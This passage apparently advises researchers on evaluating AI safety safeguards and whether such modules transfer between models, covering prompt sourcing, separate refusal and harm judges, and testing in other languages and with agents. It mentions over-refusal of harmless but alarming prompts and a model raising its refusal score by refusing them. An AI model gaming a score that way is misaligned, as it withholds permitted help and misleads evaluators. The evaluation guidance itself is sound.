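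Researchers should draw the harmful prompts from at least two sources, including one not used to build or tune the safeguard. They should use one judge to measure refusal and another to measure harm, and give both the prompt as well as the response. Checking responses for coherence and having a person read a sample would catch most fragments. Researchers should report over-refusal separately, measured on harmless prompts that sound alarming. Seth and colleagues exclude it from their average refusal score so that a model can't improve that score by refusing those harmless prompts. If the product will work in Portuguese, hold long conversations or call tools, researchers should also test the original and protected models under those conditions. For agents, they should report refused, failed and completed tasks separately.

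To claim that a module transfers, developers need all of this for a recipient they didn't use to build it. They also need to compare the module on that recipient with a safeguard trained directly on the recipient, to show how much protection is lost in the transfer, and with a random change of the same size, to show that the gain comes from what the module learned.
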